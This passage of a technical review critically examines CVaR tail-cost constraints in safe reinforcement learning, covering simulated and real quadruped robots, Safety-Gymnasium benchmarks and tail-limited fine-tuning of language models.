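The EcoAnt figures do not show how much reward an agent must give up to meet a 2% limit, because Canary's violation rate was a tenth of the limit and CVaR-CPO's was above it. CPO with the indicator gives a better idea, since it earned 203 with a violation rate of 3.0% that barely varied between runs. An error that consistent is systematic, so a designer might remove it by setting the limit to 1% instead of 2%. If that worked, the policy would probably earn far more than 81. Tangri and Calliess did not try stricter settings for the baselines, so the table does not show which method earns the most at a given level of safety.

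Canary's caution comes mainly from Cantelli's inequality. If costs are exponentially distributed, a policy that just meets the constraint at ε = 0.02 exceeds the cost limit d in only 0.03% of episodes. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, the constraint was so strict that none of the 60 runs satisfied it on average in the second half of training. It requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below d, but the typical distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%, so the evidence that these policies met the 2% target is their measured violation rates.

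In a separate test on IcyLake with 500 runs per setting, Canary's violation rate was two to four times lower than each ε Tangri and Calliess chose. A designer who can measure violation rates safely, for instance in a simulator, could raise ε until the measured rate reaches the target and recover some of the lost reward. But measuring the rate of a one-in-10,000 disaster would take tens of thousands of episodes.

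### Gaussian tails

The same distances show that a Gaussian can be a poor model of these costs. A normally distributed cost exceeds its mean by 6.1 standard deviations about once in a billion episodes, and by 5.0 about once in several million. The measured violation rate was roughly two million times the first of these rates on EcoAnt, and 30,000 times the second on PointGoal.

These ratios overstate the error a Gaussian method would make at ε = 0.02, because such a method does not rely on the curve that far into the tail. A policy that just meets the Gaussian CVaR limit has a mean cost 2.42 standard deviations below d, so by Cantelli's inequality it can exceed d in at most 15% of episodes, whatever the shape of the distribution. That bound is still more than seven times the target. We don't know how close a Gaussian method would come to it, since Tangri and Calliess compared only methods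 that learn from fresh episodes and left out WCSAC.

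## CVaR-constrained PPO on a four-legged robot

All the experiments described so far ran in simulators. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained walking policies in simulation under a CVaR constraint, then tested them on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The robot must follow commands for speed and turning rate. Because the terrain is not known in advance, Zeng and Dixit trained several policies with different tail fractions and let the robot choose among them as it walked.

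### A lower limit on return

The method has no separate safety cost. It maximises the mean return and requires the worst ε of episodes to have an average return of at least ℓ:

maximise E[R] subject to CVaR(R) ≥ ℓ

The CVaR here is the average of the lowest returns. Setting C = −R and d = −ℓ turns the constraint into the one used in the earlier sections. Zeng and Dixit prefer constraining the CVaR to maximising it directly because the policy can still learn from its good episodes through the mean return.

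A failure counts only to the extent that it lowers the return. The robot gets reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, minus penalties for tilting, bouncing, high torques and jerky movement. A fall lowers the return mainly because the robot stops getting the tracking reward, so a fall near the end of an episode matters less than one near the start. A robot that stands still on a slope also has a low return, although it is in no danger. A collision that damages something without slowing or tilting the robot hardly counts. A separate cost would let the designer decide what counts. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a separate safety cost, with a critic that predicts its quantiles.

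The limit ℓ also moves during training. After each batch, the algorithm sets

ℓ ← 0.3 · VaR(R) + 0.7 · ℓ

The VaR of the return is never below its CVaR, so once returns level off, the policy cannot meet the limit unless all the returns in its tail are equal. If returns are normally distributed and ε = 0.25, the CVaR is 0.6 standard deviations below the VaR. While the limit is unmet, the multiplier λ keeps rising until it reaches its preset maximum, and from then on the algorithm maximises a fixed blend of the mean and the CVaR. Zeng and Dixit intend this constant pressure on the tail, but as a result a designer cannot choose a minimum return and expect the finished policy to meet it.

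### The tail penalty inside PPO's loss

The Lagrangian and its gradients are those of Chow and colleagues with the signs reversed. Zeng and Dixit found that using the policy gradient directly was fragile, because at a small ε a single noisy batch can change the policy enough to ruin it. Waiting for complete episodes is also inefficient when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel.

They therefore put the tail penalty into PPO's loss. PPO collects a batch of experience and takes several gradient steps on it. Let w be an action's new probability divided by its probability when PPO collected the batch, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO increases wA, but its clipping removes the incentive to raise w above 1 + k for a good action or lower it below 1 − k for a bad one. The new objective is

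E[clipped wA] − (λ/ε) · E[min(w, 1 + k′) · X],  with X = (ν − R̃)⁺

Here k and k′ are small constants and R̃ is an estimate of the return. The second term makes every action in a bad stretch of experience less likely, in proportion to the shortfall X. The variables ν and λ keep their own gradients, without clipping.

The printed formula clips the wrong side of the penalty. If an action had probability 0.5 and k′ = 0.2, ordinary PPO would stop discouraging it once its probability fell to 0.4. The printed penalty keeps discouraging the action below 0.4, but stops if the reward term raises its probability above 0.6. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, when w = 1, so a very bad episode still produces a very large first step. The code may differ from the formula.

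The return estimate avoids the wait for complete episodes. It adds up the rewards over T steps and uses an ordinary critic V for the rest:

R̃ = Σₜ γᵗrₜ + γᵀV(s_T)

This hides any randomness after step T, because V predicts a mean. Suppose the robot falls in one episode out of ten, and an episode returns 0 if it falls and 100 otherwise. If the fall comes after step T and nothing observed by then predicts it, R̃ is 90 in every episode. The estimated CVaR at ε = 0.1 is then 90, but the true value is 0. A quantile critic could preserve the spread of returns after step T.

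Training used 2,048 simulated robots for 30,000 steps and took about 15 minutes. In ten runs at ε = 0.25, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar mean return. CPPO, the Lagrangian method from the previous section, was unstable and slower. It lacks the clipping and the shortened return estimate, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. Return capping and PPO with a quantile critic, which both maximise the CVaR directly, tended to learn less from successful episodes. The curves plot only mean returns in the training environment, so they do not show whether the constraint improved the tail.

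### Six policies under eight disturbances

Zeng and Dixit trained separate policies at ε = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and one with ordinary PPO. They trained all of them on flat ground, with random variation in the joint controllers and noise in the sensor readings. The constraint covers only those conditions, so they had to test whether it helped in others.

| Simulated disturbance | Best policy |
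|---|---|
| Speed measurements drift | ε = 0.05 |
| Joint commands arrive 0.05 seconds late | ε = 0.05 |
| Rough ground with height differences up to 10 cm | ε = 0.05 |
| A random push every five seconds | ε = 0.05 |
| Random ground friction | ε = 0.25 |
| Old sensor readings often replace new ones | ε = 0.25 |
| Joint controllers much stiffer or softer than in training | PPO |
| A 20-degree slope | PPO |

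Each entry is based on ten training runs per policy, with 1,000 simulated robots per run. According to the paper's abstract, the risk-aware policy has nearly twice the mean and tail performance of the baselines, but that result comes only from comparing ε = 0.05 with PPO on the first two disturbances.

The tests also reset the robots every 100 steps, or two seconds at the real robot's rate of 50 commands per second. This leaves little time for slow failures to develop.

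No tail fraction was best in every condition, and it is hard to predict which will be best in a given one. Zeng and Dixit describe the last two conditions as the closest to training, but the policies had never trained on a slope. A designer who does not know the terrain therefore needs several policies, or one that can adjust.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that a single network can cover a range of tail fractions. Their language model takes the tail fraction ε as an input and maximises the CVaR of its reward at that ε. They trained it at five values of ε and tested it at values in between. On a safety task at ε = 0.2, its CVaR was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only at that value. A robot could use the same design instead of storing a separate network for each tail fraction.

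### Tests on the physical robot

Zeng and Dixit compared ε = 0.05, ε = 0.25 and PPO on the Go2 on flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft 11 cm cones hidden underneath. A motion-capture system measured the robot's speed. In the table, time means time to finish on flat ground and the ramp (lower is better) and time before failure on grass (higher is better, and 80 seconds counts as success).

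| Terrain | Policy | Success rate | Time (seconds) | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | ε = 0.05 | 100% | 18.0 | 1.05 |
| Flat | ε = 0.25 | 100% | 15.0 | 1.31 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 12.0 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | ε = 0.05 | 55% | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| Ramp | ε = 0.25 | 70% | 12.5 | 1.32 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 7.4 | 1.18 |
| Grass | ε = 0.05 | 85% | 77.0 | 1.01 |
| Grass | ε = 0.25 | 60% | 59.2 | 1.14 |
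| Grass | PPO | 55% | 64.2 | 1.09 |

The paper reports 15 trials per policy and terrain, but 15 trials cannot produce a success rate of 55% or 70%. All the reported rates are possible with 20 trials. With 20 trials each, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as 70% versus 30% about one time in 40, and a gap as large as 85% versus 55% about one time in 12. So the advantage of ε = 0.25 over PPO on the ramp is fairly convincing, while the advantage of ε = 0.05 on grass is less certain.

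The success rates also combine failures of different severity. On the ramp, the ε = 0.05 policy often failed to climb, whereas PPO tended to lose its balance. Only the loss of balance is likely to damage the robot.

PPO was the best policy on the simulated slope but had the lowest success rate on the real ramp, where unexpected contacts disrupted it. In the physical test on grass, the robot sometimes stopped advancing under the ε = 0.05 policy when a cone trapped its foot, which was not among the eight simulated disturbances.

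Such tests reveal very little about rare failures. A policy that falls in one attempt out of ten has a 21% chance of completing 15 trials without a fall, so even the perfect record on flat ground does not rule out frequent falls. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 67 hours of walking at 80 seconds per trial.

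### Choosing a policy while walking

To choose among the three policies, the robot uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which repeatedly selects one of several options and learns their average payoffs from the results. The payoff here is the total reward over ten steps, or a fifth of a second. The robot can compute this reward from its own measurements and needs no map of the terrain. Before each selection, the algorithm gives every policy a score:

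score = average return + √(2V ln(3/δₑ)/N) + 3B ln(3/δₑ)/N

N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the policy, V is the variance of the policy's returns, and B is the range of possible returns. The error allowance δₑ = δ/(Ke²) shrinks as the selection number e grows, where K is the number of policies and δ is a constant. The algorithm selects the policy with the highest score. The added terms are larger for policies with few trials or variable returns, so that the algorithm does not reject a policy after one unlucky attempt.

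Zeng and Dixit ran the bandit seven times on each terrain. After 5,000 steps, or about two minutes, it always selected PPO on flat ground and ε = 0.25 on the ramp, the policies with the highest reward per second. On grass it still split its choices between ε = 0.25 (53%) and PPO (47%).

The formula should not settle this quickly. With three policies, 500 selections and δ = 0.1, the last term is about 51B/N, so a policy with 100 trials would still receive a bonus of half the full range of returns. The implementation presumably used a smaller bonus. Frequent switching also makes it harder to tell which policy caused a fall. If one policy leaves the robot off balance and the next is in control when it falls, the second policy gets the low return.

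On grass, the bandit stopped using the ε = 0.05 policy, which had the highest success rate, because it earned the least reward per second. Selecting by average return can therefore undo the protection that the CVaR constraint provided during training. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit does not favour safer policies with lower rewards and leave a risk-sensitive version to future work.

### Tail limits for language models

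Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, fine-tune a language model under a limit on the tail of a learned harm score. In the CVaR version, the upper quantiles of harm must be at least 10 lower on average than those of the starting model, but increases are ignored, so a model could lower half of the tail by 20, raise the other half by 100 and still pass. The algorithm estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and credits each response for every quantile it does not exceed. Like TQPO, it leaves out the density at each quantile, and with several quantiles this gives the thin far tail too little weight. The scoring model that guided training rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses safe, compared with 93% under a limit on mean harm, though the CVaR version was less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, a separate judge model rated the CVaR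 version less harmful in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a difference well within the variation between the three training runs.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They require that at most 5% of a set of safe example answers lose more than 0.1 in log-probability. To obtain a gradient, they replace the count of violations with a ramp that, at their settings, equals the CVaR formula with ν fixed at 0. The average loss in log-probability, with gains counted as zero, must then be at most 0.005. They change each fine-tuning step only as much as needed to meet this limit. In one test, Qwen-3.5-4B learned to classify film reviews from data in which half the examples were harmful. Afterwards, 34% of its replies to harmful prompts were harmful, close to the 35% before this fine-tuning and well below the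 55% without the constraint. On mathematics problems, the constraint reduced harmful replies from 64% to 36%, but it also reduced accuracy from 63% to 27%.

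## A test of the episode-cost tail in Safety-Gymnasium

The robot experiments in the previous sections use different tail fractions, cost limits and episode lengths, and some report only the mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming apply one measurement to many algorithms. They ask which policies have dangerous tails and when training can bring a tail within the cost limit without giving up the reward.

### The protocol

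The tests use navigation tasks with hazards to avoid and locomotion tasks in which a simulated legged body runs under a speed limit. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, or 1 for each kind of violation in the navigation tasks. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25.

Most policies train for a million steps and then run for 100 test episodes, during which they take the mean of their action distribution instead of a random sample. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its ten highest-cost test episodes have an average cost of at most 25, so its estimated CVaR at ε = 0.1 is within the limit. In the main comparison, a method counts as safe on a task only if every training run ends with a tail-safe policy.

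This CVaR is at most ten times the mean cost, so a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees tail safety. The test can therefore use results from papers that report only means.

### Five standard algorithms

The first test covers five algorithms that limit the mean cost. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to TRPO, the trust-region method that CPO builds on. FOCOPS is a simpler method related to CPO.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, ε = 0.1 | CVaR ÷ limit |
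|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
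| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine rows is tail-safe, and in eight of them the mean cost also exceeds the limit. Only CPO's row is safe on average, like the 90/10 example. The worst tenth of its episodes contribute 13.9 of its mean cost of 19, and the rest average less than 6. SAC-Lagrangian's policies on PointGoal1 average a cost of 40 even outside their worst tenth, so their high costs extend well beyond the tail.

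These algorithms can do better than they did in the table. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, measured a reward of 19.0 and a mean cost of 22.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. Plain PPO, which has no cost limit, had a reward of 26.3 and a mean cost of 48.2, almost exactly where three of the constrained algorithms in the table ended. Short training is a likely reason for the weaker results in the table. With the batches of 20,000 steps that Ji and colleagues used, a million steps would give TRPO-Lagrangian only 50 batches to raise its multiplier and change its policy.

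### Four stronger kinds of constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to control the tail on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with four families of methods, in 38 training runs:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts how close the agent is to a violation. Its training target is the larger of the current violation (0 or 1) and the discounted prediction for the next state. Some versions multiply this prediction by a penalty weight. Others maximise reward where the critic predicts safety and minimise the predicted danger everywhere else.
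- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The policy sees what share of the cost limit is left, as in Sauté. Once the share is negative, a penalty replaces the reward at every step.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The critic still predicts the mean cost, but λ responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes.
- **Quantile-CVaR critic (9 runs).** The critic predicts 32 quantiles, the actor's penalty is the average of the upper ones, and λ responds to the measured CVaR of episode costs. This is close to WCSAC's actor with SL-SAC's multiplier.

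All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. The two families tested on PointButton1 had almost no reward and CVaRs between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ close to zero kept a high reward, and their mean costs were far above the limit.

Each run used a different configuration, so a poor result could come from either the configuration or chance. The standard 100-episode test covers only 17 of the policies, all on PointGoal1 and one of them unconstrained. The multiplier λ was also very noisy in some configurations. With ten episodes and ε = 0.1, the CVaR is the cost of the worst episode, so a single episode can determine the change in λ.

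Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, so penalising danger also discourages the robot from doing the task. That could explain the lost reward, but not why the tail stayed so high. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that the robot starts each episode in a safe region and can avoid all cost by standing still. On PointGoal1, where the obstacles do not move by themselves, a motionless robot would therefore earn about as much reward as these policies, and its CVaR would be zero. The algorithms did not find this policy, which is a failure of optimisation.

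Among navigation episodes recorded from a related method, those with the highest cost accumulated violations over long stretches. This would happen if a robot had learned to move very little but sometimes drifted into a hazard and stayed there. Always taking the mean action could make this worse by removing the random movements that might have freed the robot.

### OQ-SAC

For the main comparison, Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC, which explores where its critics disagree. Their version, optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC), has three reward critics and three cost critics with 16 quantiles each. The actor's penalty is λ times the average of the four highest quantiles, so the penalty uses ε = 0.25, while the test uses ε = 0.1.

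OQ-SAC keeps ORAC's optimistic exploration but shifts a sampled action instead of the policy's average action, always by 3% of the maximum action size.

OQ-SAC also oversamples costly steps when training its critics, drawing a quarter of each batch from the costliest tenth of the stored steps. This gives the critics more examples of violations but distorts the probabilities they learn. Suppose a tenth of all stored steps are costly, and a particular action also incurs a cost one time in ten. Costly outcomes then make up 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 32.5% of that action's training examples, and the critics learn this inflated share. The quantile-CVaR family in the previous test used the same sampling.

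OQ-SAC differs most from the other methods in keeping λ fixed. Tetteh and Fleming set it by hand to between 20 and 30 for locomotion and between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation, where rewards are much smaller. They chose a fixed value after a single run on the Ant task, using a multiplier that responded to costs, ended with a reward of −628. As a result, OQ-SAC's training does not use the limit of 25. The algorithm maximises reward minus a risk penalty weighted by λ, so whether the policy meets the limit depends on how well the designer chose λ.

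### Locomotion and navigation

On the four locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming compared OQ-SAC with two mean-cost methods and the Gaussian version of WCSAC. Each result averages three training runs, except the OQ-SAC result on Walker2d, which averages five.

| Task | OQ-SAC reward | CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian reward | CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian reward | CVaR | WCSAC reward | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
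| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 | 1,016 | 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 | 481 | 34 |

OQ-SAC was safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, but one of its five runs on Walker2d had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, although it limits only the mean. Requiring every run to be safe is stricter with five runs than with three. If each run had an 80% chance of being safe, all three runs would be safe 51% of the time, and all five 33%.

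WCSAC was safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its reward on Ant was negative. This is a weak test of WCSAC because Tetteh and Fleming fixed its multiplier λ at 5 on all four tasks, whereas the published algorithm adjusts it. OQ-SAC had a separate and much larger multiplier for most tasks.

None of the three methods in the navigation comparison was safe on any task:

| Task | OQ-SAC reward | Mean cost | CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian reward | Mean cost | CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian reward | Mean cost | CVaR |
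|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 | 5.5 | 90 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 | 7.0 | 71 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 | 4.0 | 143 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 | 0.6 | 49 | 396 |

OQ-SAC had higher tail costs than SAC-Lagrangian on three of the four tasks, although only OQ-SAC penalises the tail. PointPush1 has the study's clearest examples of high tail costs hidden by a low mean. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost there is 8, less than a third of the limit, and about 95% of it comes from the worst tenth of episodes.

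### Penalising the mean worked as well

Tetteh and Fleming removed OQ-SAC's two main components one at a time on HalfCheetah and Hopper. One variant averages all 16 quantiles, so it penalises the mean cost, and the other omits the exploratory shift.

| Variant | HalfCheetah reward | CVaR | Hopper reward | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
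| No exploratory shift | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

Every run was tail-safe, and neither component increased the reward. On HalfCheetah, though, full OQ-SAC trained for only half as long as the variants, and on Hopper the differences are within the spread between runs. Tetteh and Fleming did not test a version that lacked both components.

The fixed multiplier probably explains why the choice of penalty mattered so little. On HalfCheetah, λ is 25 and the policy's reward is about 2.9 per step, so the penalty for one step above the speed limit cancels the reward from nearly nine steps. If the robot can avoid this penalty by running slightly slower, it will, whether the penalty applies to the mean or the tail. Once violations have almost disappeared, the mean and the CVaR of the episode cost are both close to zero.

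Lowering the limit on the mean cost also produced tail-safe policies in single runs. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a training limit of 10 and on Hopper with a limit of 5, with rewards of 1,693 and 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Hopper with a limit of 5 and earned 1,319, but no tested limit made it safe on HalfCheetah. With the ordinary limit of 25, however, Ji and colleagues had obtained a reward of 3,025 from PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, with no cost in their test episodes. The large tails of the mean-cost methods on this task are therefore better explained by their training than by the use of a limit on the mean.

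### Are safe, high-reward episodes the explanation?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. They tested one OQ-SAC policy per task on 200 episodes. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, 100% and 99.5% of episodes stayed within the cost limit, with median rewards above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no reward, and on PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward. The Walker2d policy was unusually good, since the five runs on that task had an average reward of 1,617.

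This explanation is nearly circular. If the ten costliest of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, at least one of them must be within the limit, and so must the other 90, so at least 91 of the 100 are safe. If the mean reward is also high, most of those 91 will normally have a high reward too. Frequent safe, high-reward episodes are therefore part of what it means to control the tail without losing reward. Their frequency could predict success only if it were measured before the constraint was applied, for example in an unconstrained policy.

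Tetteh and Fleming also consider the shape of the cost distribution. On HalfCheetah, a SAC-Lagrangian policy produced separate groups of low-cost and high-cost episodes, and 85 of 200 episodes had costs above 250. On PointButton1, the costs were more spread out, and six episodes exceeded 250. But they compared one policy per task, and the tasks differ in much more than the shape of their cost distributions.

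The confounding is complete in their data, because at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task. To vary the difficulty within navigation, Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each number, with λ = 0.06.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the limit | Reward in those episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
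| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and earned high rewards, yet the policy was not tail-safe. With two hazards, the robot made no progress, and its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.2. Two hazards are unlikely to be harder than four, so this run probably just went wrong, which shows that a single run per setting is weak evidence.

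In the runs with one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, about what Ji and colleagues' unconstrained PPO earned on the standard task. The robot may have been driving towards its goals and taking the penalty for any hazards in the way. The penalty for an unsafe step is only about twice the average reward per step, which is much weaker than on HalfCheetah. If so, the table shows how the number of hazards affects a robot that mostly ignores them, but not whether a careful robot could have controlled the tail.

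### Constraint, optimiser or task

The choice of constraint is the least likely cause of the failure in navigation. Mean limits, CVaR penalties, feasibility critics and budget tracking all failed there, while mean and CVaR penalties both succeeded in locomotion. These experiments are weak evidence for or against tail constraints, because no CVaR constraint controlled the tail where an equally well-tuned mean constraint failed to.

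There is much more evidence against the optimisers. They miss the option of standing still, and they sometimes incur higher costs under a stricter limit. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that lowering PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 2 made both reward and safety worse. Any policy that meets a limit of 2 also meets a limit of 25, so the stricter limit cannot have made the safe policies unavailable.

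*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes one way that an optimiser can lose reward unnecessarily. Suppose an agent can stop or continue to a second state, where one action is safe and rewarding and the other is unsafe. While the agent still sometimes takes the unsafe action, continuing has an expected cost. If every update makes the largest possible immediate reduction in cost, as CPO's recovery step does, the agent never becomes more likely to continue. An agent that initially continues half the time can then earn at most half of the best reward, although a policy with no cost and the full reward exists. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to also improve the reward.

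Other work suggests that tail control is possible on PointGoal1. McCarthy and colleagues' tail methods greatly reduced the worst costs on a shortened version with little loss of reward, after training for five million steps, five times as long as Tetteh and Fleming. Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the consequences of its actions. On PointGoal1 it matched the reward of an unconstrained agent of the same type while keeping its mean cost close to zero. If that mean was below 2.5, the tail was safe too, although each measurement used only ten episodes. The 2025 world-model paper, however, found that SafeDreamer's low costs came with a considerable loss of reward and that the agent failed to learn some tasks with more complex robots.

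Longer training does not remove the difference between navigation and locomotion tasks. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong trained for 20 million steps and tried to eliminate costs completely. With their method, 98% to 100% of episodes had no cost on two locomotion tasks, but only 68% did on PointGoal2. No method they tested was nearly perfect on the harder navigation tasks. They attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients.

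One of their results is for a navigation task without the usual difficulty. In CarCircle2, a car-like robot earns reward by circling an area without crossing its walls. Wagner and colleagues report a mean cost of 0.28, so the CVaR at ε = 0.1 was at most 2.8, well within a limit of 25. The policy gave up some reward but clearly did the task, earning 7.5 compared with 13 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which had a mean cost of 18.

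Randomness may be the more important difference. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) considers circle tasks easier because their constraints are not random, and velocity tasks easier because they have no obstacles or random elements. In the other navigation tasks, the hazards are placed differently in each episode, so the robot must learn a general way of avoiding them. One could test this by training on PointGoal1 with a fixed layout and on HalfCheetah with a speed limit that the agent can see and that changes each episode. If randomness is the cause, the cost tail should become easier to control on PointGoal1 and harder to control on HalfCheetah.
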